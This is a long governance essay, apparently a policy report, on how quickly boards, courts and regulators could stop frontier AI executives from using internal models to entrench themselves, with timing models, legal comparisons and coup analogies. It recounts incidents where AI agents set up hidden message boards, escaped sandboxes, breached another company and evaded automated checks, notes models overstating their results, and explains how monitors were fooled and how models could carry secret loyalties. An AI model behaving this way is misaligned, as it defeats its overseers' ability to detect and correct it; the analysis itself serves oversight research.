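# How fast boards, regulators and courts could respond to AI-enabled misconduct by a frontier developer's leaders

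## What must happen between a warning and a stop?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, and their leaders can use those models before anyone else. Suppose an engineer at one of these companies learns on a Monday that several executives have been using an unreleased model to secure their own position. With its help, they have drafted governance changes that would prevent the directors from dismissing them, and they are working out how to keep regulators from intervening. The engineer has reason to worry but not enough evidence to prove anything. Who could the engineer tell, and could that person or body stop the executives in time?

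The executives are entrenching themselves, which means taking steps that make leaders hard to remove or restrain by any lawful means. Milder forms of entrenchment are common in companies, such as founders' shares that carry extra votes. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains why a powerful model might make the worse forms easier. In its hypothetical, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model and come to use it for their own ends, perhaps without having planned to. Corporate abuse has usually left a paper trail and needed subordinates, who can refuse or tell others, but a capable model could do much of the subordinates' work.

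### Models that outsiders have not seen

A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence, whether or not its developer has released it. Legislators need something easier to measure than capability, so California's law on frontier developers, *SB 53* (2025), covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

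Developers commonly use their best models internally before releasing them. Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, revised May 2026) that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before the public could. According to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Anthropic has described its Mythos model as "widely used internally" late in its development. The practice may grow, though the evidence for this is the expectations of a small sample. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected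 public release.

Outsiders learn about a released model because users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. A model used only inside the company produces none of these signals. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators therefore cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal models exist, what those models can do or what staff do with them. The internal version may also have fewer safeguards. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and the executives in the hypothetical might have access to one.

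California requires large developers to summarize their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and send the summaries to its Office of Emergency Services. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for anyone independent to check the summaries. At American nuclear plants, by contrast, the regulator has on-site inspectors with live monitoring data.

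### Control, and the time it takes

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on the governance of frontier AI, defines control in a way that suits the engineer's problem. A person has control if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse what has happened, all while stepping in can still change the outcome, and if they will answer for failing to do so. Being able to warn, audit or publish is not enough.

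By that standard, nobody in the hypothetical has control. The engineer can detect misconduct and might challenge it. A judge can stop it and sometimes reverse it, but has no way to notice it until somebody files a case. The paper mostly addresses reckless development, and its proposed reforms begin inside the company, with a named person answerable for each major decision. That helps less when the named people are the ones misbehaving. In this case, somebody the executives do not command must have the power to stop them, and that person starts out not knowing what is going on.

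Five stages lead from the executives' first improper act to a stop that works, and the response time is their total length.

The detection lag is the time before someone able to report an act understands what it is. It can be long even when the evidence is in plain view. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Those engineers had full access, and no executive was hiding the agents' activity from them. Leaders who want to conceal something should be able to delay detection for more than two months, though a single incident is not enough to estimate how much longer.

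The reporting stage begins when the engineer understands the problem and ends when they tell someone. In that time, they have to decide whether to speak, probably find a lawyer, and choose a recipient, meaning any person or body an insider can warn.

The recipient of a warning must verify it. Without access to the company's systems, the recipient has only one employee's account and the executives' denial. Access helps, but the work is still slow. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, recently spent three weeks probing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for weaknesses. Rein was not testing an accusation or working against the company.

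Decision is the step where the recipient chooses to act. A recipient who has the power to act may not use it. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Enforcement covers everything between the decision and the moment when the executives have in fact stopped.

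On the other side of the comparison is entrenchment time, which runs from the same first improper act to the point after which lawful correction no longer works. Intervention is in time only if

detection + reporting + verification + decision + enforcement < entrenchment time.

Both clocks start at the first improper act, so by the Monday on which the engineer finds out, the executives may be weeks ahead. Put in some invented but not outlandish figures, in days:

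60 + 7 + 21 + 1 + 1 = 90.

Faster decisions can save at most the time that decisions now take. If the executives need 75 days and the response takes 90, they finish 15 days before they can be stopped. If a judge ruled instantly instead of in a day, the response would take 89 days, and the executives would still finish first. Halving the detection lag would shorten the response to 60 days, which is soon enough to stop them.

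The sum is a simplification, because stages can overlap and entrenchment time can change. A court can restrain someone while it is still working out what happened. An order that blocks one step needed for entrenchment, such as a change to the voting rules, gives everyone else longer to act. Entrenchment time is also the least certain number in the comparison, because estimates of it rest on scenarios and forecasts.

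### Who could receive the warning

Recipients of a warning differ in what they can do about it, and four kinds of power are easy to confuse. Asking means putting a question to the company without being able to compel a proper answer. Investigating means compelling documents, testimony or access. Ordering means imposing a legal duty to stop. Physically stopping means ensuring that the model no longer runs for the executives, even if they object.

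| Recipient | Ask | Investigate | Order | Physically stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Yes | Yes, often through outside lawyers | Yes, and it can ordinarily dismiss the chief executive | Only if staff obey it |
| Courts | Only after someone brings a case | Mostly through evidence from the parties | Yes | Through marshals or other officers |
| Securities and consumer regulators | Yes | Yes | Some orders directly, others through a court | No |
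| State attorneys general | Yes | Yes | Usually through a court | Only with police and a legal basis |
| AI regulators | Yes | European Commission: yes. California: mainly reviews reports | European Commission: interim measures. California: none under SB 53 | No |
| National executive | Yes | Yes, through its agencies | Where a statute allows | Yes, through police and marshals |
| Legislature | Yes | Yes, by summoning witnesses and papers | Only by passing a law | No |

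Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, for most laboratories today, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. This is a fair description of the outside evaluators whom developers invite in, but it understates the powers of governments. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access may include everything the provider's own employees can reach, and officials may have the provider switch off logging that would track what they look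 at.

Each public authority can act only on a breach of the laws it enforces, and the engineer's warning that the company's leaders are putting themselves beyond control does not identify such a breach. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission would look at whether the company had misled investors, and the Federal Trade Commission would look for unfair or deceptive business practices.

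California's law was written with frontier models in mind, but it fits this case badly. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. In that incident the model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed what would be a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A model that does exactly what its executives ask, under their supervision, is hard to fit into that definition. The engineer might do better to show that the company had broken its own published safety framework or had made false statements about it. Even then, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the statute gives nobody the power to halt the model. The injunctions it provides for protect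 employees from retaliation.

Physical power is the scarcest of the four. An order stops nothing until someone with the right permissions shuts off access, and those people work for the company or for the cloud provider that hosts the model. If they don't act, officers have to enforce the order in person. In the United States, the marshals who carry out federal court orders belong to the executive branch, so even a court depends on another recipient for enforcement as a last resort.

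### Orders that come before the facts are settled

Lawyers have long dealt with harm that could happen before they can prove their case, usually by seeking a provisional order. These orders differ mainly in how much the applicant must show to get one.

A temporary restraining order (TRO) is a short emergency court order that, according to the U.S. Courts website, forbids certain actions until a full hearing can take place. Rule 65 of the federal civil rules, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026), lets a judge issue a TRO before the other side has heard of the case. The applicant must swear to specific facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable injury. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension.

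The injury must be to the applicant, which is a problem for an engineer who fears harm to the company or the public. The applicant must also have standing, the legal right to bring the claim. A director or an attorney general would probably be better placed to apply, so the engineer must first convince one of them.

A preliminary injunction is a court order, made after a hearing, that binds a party until the court decides the case. It lasts longer than a TRO, but the other side must have notice of the application, so executives who are still at work would know about it before the court ruled. The courts of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, also use status quo orders in disputes over who runs a company. These orders limit what the people in control may do until judgment.

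Regulators have a counterpart in interim measures, orders made during an investigation, before any final finding. The European Commission may impose them on a model provider even before it opens formal proceedings, if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers, and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. The regulation containing this power entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

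It is unclear whether the power would apply to the executives' model. The regulation's example is keeping a model off the market, and the executives' model was never on the market. Pistillo treats it as an open question whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Commission's more ordinary power, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, is to "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine, but a fine takes longer because the Commission must first give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

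The strongest instrument is a stop-first power, the legal authority to halt an activity at once and hear the company afterwards. An official who holds this power does not need to persuade a judge first, but some of the halts will be mistakes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy in general. Evidence of risk comes slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed.

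A stop-first power postpones most of the verification until after the stop. If two days of checking were enough to justify a halt, the hypothetical case would take 60 + 7 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 71 days, just under the executives' 75. The first 67 of those days would pass before the warning reached any recipient.

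## How fast could a company's leaders entrench themselves with frontier models?

The executives in the hypothetical case needed 75 days, but that figure is invented, and no known case supplies a better one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, April 2025), one of the fullest analyses of the danger, gives no timetable either. It covers a more ambitious crime, the seizure of a whole country, and assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and hacking, which nobody had at the time. But it divides the danger into three risk factors, and it is easier to estimate how long each would take than to estimate the total.

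### What leaders could gain from AI, and how soon

With a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader, an executive would not need willing subordinates, and a general would not need soldiers. Putting the systems in place is the slow part, because someone has to automate the jobs and decide whose instructions the AI follows when the chief executive and the company's rules conflict. Forethought imagines a company that replaces its senior engineers with AI trained to follow any legal instruction, after management argues that stricter ethical limits would hurt productivity. Nobody needs to be planning a takeover at that point. Once the automation is complete, though, a leader no longer has to spend months winning people over or replacing those who refuse. Forethought does not expect full automation overnight, but thinks that competition or a crisis such as a war could speed it up.

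AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while pursuing one person's interests. In April 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model such a loyalty without anyone noticing, because the work would take a lot of technical labour and the deception would be easy to discover. AI that can do AI research would shorten this work and reduce the number of people who see it. It would shorten the next stage less, because the model would still have to pass other people's tests and spread to the institutions where its loyalty would matter, perhaps over several generations of models.

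The risk of exposure also has no fixed end date. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson pointed out that someone might invent a new test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the model and find out what the company had done. He suspected that leaders considering this route might keep concluding, until quite late in AI's development, that they could get caught.

A developer's leaders can get exclusive access to powerful capabilities much more quickly, because they have it by default. They can use a model for months before its release, and Forethought expects that some would demand access without monitoring, arguing that it made them more productive or reduced the company's legal exposure. Forethought's boldest claims about how fast leaders could then get work done are that a future AI system might do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day, and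 that one developer's systems might contribute more to military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Both claims assume AI far more capable than that of April 2025, and the military claim also assumes an enormous number of copies working at once.

Executives who want to stop their directors from dismissing them need legal analysis, a good sense of how each director will react and a plan for dealing with regulators. AI could help with all of this well before it could design an army, and even if the government had automated none of its work. Exclusive access to advanced AI is therefore the risk factor that matters most for entrenchment inside a company. A leader with that access can also more easily create the other two risk factors, AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader and AI systems that are secretly loyal, by asking the model how to do it.

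### Long preparation and short execution

Historical coups are the nearest thing to measured cases of people putting themselves beyond lawful control, and they look extremely fast. Edward Luttwak, who published a handbook on coups in 1968, put the average coup at about 13 hours from its physical launch, according to Time's *How to Seize a Country*. The dataset in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts a coup as successful if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days.

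Coups can fail just as quickly. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes how supporters of the German officers' plot of July 1944 began to desert it late on the first afternoon, after the radio announced that Hitler was alive. The Japanese army took three days to defeat the junior officers who occupied central Tokyo in February 1936, and took that long only because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the capital.

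All of these times are measured from when the troops move, so they exclude the plotting. They also exclude slower coups, in which a sitting head of state removes the limits on their power one at a time. Davidson's example for AXRP was Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century and which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020, though it is hard to name the day the coup happened.

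A company's leaders would probably combine the two patterns, preparing covertly for a long time and then acting openly and quickly. A president can do much of the work openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step, but Davidson thinks a company seeking state power has to hide what it is doing, which makes its task technically harder. Leaders who only wanted to escape the board's control would also have good reason to stay quiet until they were ready, because the directors could still dismiss them.

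This division decides when a recipient could intervene. Let P be the length of the preparation and E the length of the execution, so that entrenchment time is P + E. Let R be the time that reporting, verification, decision and enforcement take together. A stop is in time only if

detection lag + R < P + E.

Suppose the engineer notices nothing until the leaders act openly. The detection lag then equals P, which cancels, and the condition becomes R < E. In the earlier example, R was 7 + 21 + 1 + 1 = 30 days. If the open part, E, takes three days, the response comes 27 days too late, however long the leaders spent preparing. To prevent this, the engineer would have to understand what was happening more than 27 days before the leaders acted openly.

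Before that point, there may be little visible evidence of misconduct, because honest executives also commission legal research, restrict access to sensitive models and talk to officials. Forethought similarly observes that there is no clear line between some misuse of AI systems and legal activity such as lobbying, and that the pattern might become apparent only across many sessions. Someone who receives a report about one session has reason to ask questions, but perhaps not enough evidence to justify an order.

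One feature of the open phase favours a recipient who acts quickly. Naunihal Singh, whose book on coups Orbach reviews, argues that officers mostly join the side they expect to win, whatever they think of its cause. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, and their opponents can try to convince everyone that they haven't. In Tokyo, some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels captured a major television station, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

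Something similar might happen in a company. The staff who control access to the models would have to guess who will be in charge next week, and a prompt statement from the board or a judge could change their guess before any officer arrived to enforce it. The comparison is loose, since Singh studied armies, and seven of the eight coups in the detailed case studies were in Ghana. It suggests that an order can have some effect before it is enforced, but only if it comes while people are still deciding.

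### How fast AI labour is in 2026

The covert phase is mostly research, planning and technical work, some of which AI can now do very quickly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an effort to try a new internal model on the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions in mathematics. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. A formal, computer-checked version of the proof took another 17 hours. Nearly 100 agents had already settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours.

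If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The real total was lower because staff moved some agents over from other problems partway through. Nobody has shown that an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a person's, either. Even so, this is a large amount of skilled labour for a few people to be able to use in a week. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The company announced the result and the model's existence on 8 September, a week after it started using the model.

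People remained involved throughout. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. Staff chose the problems, gave different groups of agents different versions of the question, decided which problem looked most promising and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, and OpenAI monitored them. An executive who wanted to run a secret project on that scale would have to account for the computing time and keep colleagues away from the records. But a plan for outmanoeuvring a board would need far fewer agents and would be harder to spot among a company's ordinary use of its models.

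Software engineers have had comparable results with less computing power. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. Anthropic's model Claude did the work under one engineer's supervision. The small number of people involved matters for a developer's leaders because a job of that size might once have required a team, any of whose members could have objected.

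Both projects had an unusually clear target. A computer can check a proof, and the old version of a program shows what the new one has to do. OpenAI's figures for its everyday research are lower. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents' success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

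A 46 percent success rate is very useful when someone can discard the failures, but much less useful in a plan where every step has to work. If a plan had five steps, each with a 46 percent chance of success and no retries, it would succeed about 2 percent of the time (0.46 to the fifth power). Executives can't retry as freely as mathematicians, because a failed proof harms nobody, while a clumsy approach to a director warns the director.

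The 2026 evidence supports estimating that leaders could quickly do the entrenchment tasks that people can do on a computer and check afterwards, such as drafting documents, searching records, comparing legal options and writing software. It provides little basis for estimating how long they would need to get a majority of votes or a compliant regulator.

### The case that people set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the general argument for longer timetables in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where someone can verify the answer and its performance on open-ended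 ones. Taking control of an institution is an extremely open-ended task. No program checks whether a political strategy will work, and a model has few chances to learn from trying one.

Epoch AI, a research group, found a weakness of this kind in AI research, the work AI companies know best. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

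The first two models' write-ups also overstated their results. An honest research team can ask colleagues to check a doubtful report, but a chief executive who has excluded colleagues to keep them from objecting or exposing the plan has also lost the people most likely to notice that it does not work.

These findings are evidence against Forethought's more dramatic scenarios, at least for the models Epoch AI tested. They are weaker evidence against entrenchment in a company, because Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe effects across society, which depend on millions of people changing how they work. Leaders who want to avoid dismissal need only a handful of people to act differently, and slow habits elsewhere may help them. A board that meets every few months gives them time, as does a regulator that has not yet hired anyone who understands the technology.

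The need for cooperation is a stronger obstacle, because leaders cannot remove it by working faster. Employees maintain the systems, cloud providers and chip makers supply the computing power, and officials decide whether to investigate. Any of them might refuse to go along. Davidson told AXRP that if a developer announced a coup to its staff and asked them to keep quiet, the plan would backfire. Unarmed people have defeated coups by refusing to cooperate, even when the plotters had far more force than a company's leaders. Zunes (2017) studied eight coup attempts that popular resistance defeated, including those in Bolivia in 1978 and Burkina Faso in 2015, and four that it failed to stop. Because these cases were selected, eight out of twelve is not a success rate.

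People can only refuse if they know there is something to refuse, and most of the cooperation that leaders need is passive. A cloud provider that keeps its contract running is cooperating without having decided anything. Davidson makes the same point about armed forces, where a plotter might need the loyalty of only a tenth of the automated systems if the other nine-tenths were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. In a company, everyone who waits for legal advice plays the same role as those nine-tenths. The need for cooperation would slow leaders down most when someone has to knowingly do something unusual, such as locking a colleague out or lying to an inspector.

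### Estimates for three targets

How long entrenchment takes depends on what the leaders are trying to control. The ranges in this table are rough estimates, inferred from the evidence above and from how companies and governments work. They assume models like those of late 2026.

| Target | Estimated time from the first improper act | What takes longest |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Two days to three months | Votes, notice periods and the consent of directors |
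| Control of the models | One week to six months | Dealing with the other people who can see or stop them |
| Influence over the state | Two months to several years | Officials, contracts and elections |

Leaders have control of the company when the directors and shareholders can no longer remove them in practice. They could gain it fastest where they, or an ally, already hold most of the votes. In 2018, the controlling shareholder of CBS, the American broadcaster, changed the company's bylaws within two days without AI. Gaining control would take longest where the leaders still have to win over directors or call a shareholders' meeting. AI could reduce weeks of drafting and legal research to hours, but it couldn't shorten the notice periods that the rules require.

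Two days is a minimum for another reason too. Leaders who change a bylaw become harder to remove, but a court can still strike the bylaw down. They escape lawful correction only if they use the time gained to do something a judge cannot reverse, or if the people who would carry out the judge's order stop obeying it. Controlling the models could help them achieve either.

Leaders already have access to the models, but to entrench themselves they would need control that nobody else can interrupt. Lawful correction stops working when no one willing to obey a court can shut the models off or find out what they are doing. A week might be enough in a company where a few loyal people run the systems. It would take longer if several teams and an outside cloud provider could also shut down or inspect the models, because the leaders would have to replace, mislead or persuade them, disrupting their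 work in ways that others might notice. Six months allows time for that. Training a widely used model to be secretly loyal to them would probably take longer still, and current techniques may not be good enough to keep the loyalty hidden.

Influence over the state here means enough sway over officials that none of them will act against the leaders, which does not require a coup. The leaders could conceivably gain it in two months if the government already relies on the company's models and a war or another emergency makes officials reluctant to disturb that arrangement. Otherwise, they would have to wait for contracts, appointments and elections, even if AI helped them prepare better arguments for ministers. It would also be hard to be sure of every official, because so many could act independently.

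A company would find it harder still to seize state power, and there is almost no precedent for it. The closest example Davidson gave on AXRP was the American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a much poorer country. Davidson knew of no weapons manufacturer that had tried it at home, and suggested this was because such firms need soldiers to operate their products and because they face competition from other suppliers. AI might weaken both limits. But a modern military would use hundreds of different AI systems in different equipment, and its contractors would review the designs, so a company could not easily be certain of controlling them. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by any route, at about 10 percent, without giving a time frame, and called the number "very made up".

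The invented figure of 75 days falls inside all three ranges, though near the bottom of the range for the state. The ranges are wide mainly because leaders can start from very different positions. Entrenchment time is measured from the first improper act, so it leaves out any power they gathered lawfully before then. A founder who starts with a majority of the votes, sole authority over access to the models and a large defence contract has already done most of the slow work. A hired chief executive with an independent board might need months to reach the same position, even with an identical model.

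## How long can misconduct run before a recipient hears of it?

Leaders who start to entrench themselves have some time before anyone who could stop them finds out. Nobody has measured how long a frontier developer's leaders would have. The closest evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each worked out how long their own AI agents had been breaking into computer systems.

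### What engineers saw, and when they understood it

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents in a shared internal service. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. By 26 May, an agent had reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the next security incident, in July, did not know that the agents had a message board.

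OpenAI had another chance to intervene in between. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff who responded traced it to the agents' messages but decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and the security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. Evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. On 10 July they began breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July.

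The detection lag was 69 days from the first message, but only 10 from the start of the intrusion into Hugging Face. The later activity was much harder to miss because it set off alerts and harmed another company, which announced the intrusion on 16 July. Leaders' preparations to escape their board's control would probably look more like the activity in May, which left small traces and had no obvious victim.

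At least three groups of staff knew part of what was happening before 20 July, and no executive was asking them to ignore it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research, which investigated separately, found that the agents evaded automated security checks but made less effort to avoid people. Executives would make the effort to hide from people, and they might also have the authority to decide what the company monitors, so they wouldn't need to break into anything.

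Leaders who need employees' help with misconduct would be easier to catch. If the chief executive asks an employee to falsify a record, the employee may understand what is happening within hours, which would make the detection lag for that act close to zero. The more of the work a model can do, the less often leaders have to risk involving an employee.

Anthropic's experience shows how quickly a developer can find old misconduct once it knows what to look for. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI made its involvement public, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which its Claude models had accessed real organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the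 models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, including by the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach.

Anthropic disclosed in a later assessment that its first search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August, six to eight months after it happened, while collecting transcripts for METR. The first search had left out a set of transcripts because nobody realised that those runs also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious.

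A company can evidently read a vast number of records quickly. But Anthropic's first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and there is no equally simple sign that a chief executive's request to compare voting rules is improper. Monitors that judge intent can also make mistakes. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents, one kind would have missed the case that worried the company most, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the exercise as simulated. Executives might fool a monitor similarly by describing a project as routine legal research. Someone also has to order the search, and the people it would expose are unlikely to do so.

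These lags come from a handful of incidents that someone eventually discovered. Undiscovered ones have already lasted longer, so the known cases probably make detection look faster than it is. The known cases also involve software agents that were not preparing for someone to check the records. For leaders who are trying to hide their preparations and do not need much help, a lag of two to eight months seems a reasonable guess. In the invented case, the engineer understood the problem after 60 days, which is at the fast end of that range.

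### Legal deadlines for reporting an incident

Legislators have tried to shorten the next step by making developers report serious incidents within days. The deadlines in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already apply, and those in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will apply from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), sets more precise deadlines for developers that sign it.

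| Rule | Who must report | Time limit | What starts the clock | Does misuse by leaders count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident or the imminent risk | Rarely. It must fit one of four narrow definitions |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risk | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Rarely. The definitions are the same |
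| EU, Code of Practice | Developers that have signed the code | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The developer becomes aware of the incident | Only if it causes a listed harm, such as a violation of fundamental rights |

Under the two American laws, a "critical safety incident" includes unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, if someone is injured or killed as a result. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which both laws define by the same high thresholds of injury and damage. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

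The executives in the hypothetical case have authorised access, nobody is hurt, and the model does what they ask. The definition about deception comes closest to covering their conduct. If they had trained a model to mislead the company's own safety staff, a lawyer could argue that the model was deceiving its developer, but would still have to show an increased risk of catastrophe. Neither law counts a fall in share value as damage to property, so a scheme that ruined the company's investors and left the directors powerless might never become reportable.

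The EU's list of harms is a little more promising because it includes violations of fundamental rights, as ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, notes. That might cover executives who used a model to spy on a director, but redrafting the voting rules would not normally qualify. The duty also may not apply to internal models. The Next Web interprets it as beginning when a developer places a model on the market, and the research model responsible for most of the OpenAI incident was never placed on the market. The AI Act also sets reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk AI systems, which a provider may meet with an incomplete first report, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. But whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, such as recruitment, and a general-purpose model used privately by executives would probably fall outside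 that category.

Even when an incident is reportable, the reporting period can start long after the incident occurs. Suppose a developer took 69 days to understand a reportable incident, as OpenAI did with the incident involving its agents. The developer would have to notify New York by day 72 and California by day 84. The 12-day difference is useful, but it is less than a fifth of the time the developer took to understand the incident. New York's wording may help more than its shorter limit, because a company that has the relevant facts cannot postpone the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. If OpenAI's incident had been reportable, New York could have argued that what the company's team saw in late May was enough to start the reporting period.

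When leaders are the wrongdoers, they know the facts from the first day, so the company arguably does too. But they control the people who would write the report, and nobody outside the company can tell that a deadline is running. A company that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are unlikely to worry executives who expect to be beyond anyone's control within three months.

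The engineer could report the incident instead, since both states require an office to accept incident reports from the public. Each office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so an official could lawfully leave the engineer's report unread.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU code requires a developer to follow its first report with updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Officials would learn how an incident was developing, but they would need other powers to intervene.

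### Reply times for insiders

Whistleblower laws set their own timetables. SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel through which certain employees can report anonymously. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive sets deadlines for both companies' internal channels and the public authorities that receive reports.

| Channel | Who can use it | What the reporter or directors must receive | What starts the clock | Does misuse by leaders count? |
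|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, inside the company | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Monthly updates for the reporter, and a briefing for officers and directors at least once a quarter | The employee's report | If it creates a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or breaches California's AI transparency law |
| SB 53, to the state Attorney General | The same staff | No deadline | Nothing | The same test |
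| EU directive, inside the company | People who learn of a breach through their work | Acknowledgement within 7 days and feedback within 3 months | Receipt of the report, then the acknowledgement | If it breaches EU law that the directive covers |
| EU directive, to a public authority | The same people | Acknowledgement within 7 days and feedback within 3 months, or 6 in justified cases | The same events | The same test |

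These deadlines are all for replies, so a company can meet every one of them while its executives continue the misconduct. Under the directive, feedback means telling the reporter what follow-up the recipient has taken or plans to take, and why. Under SB 53, an update saying only that the company is still investigating could be lawful.

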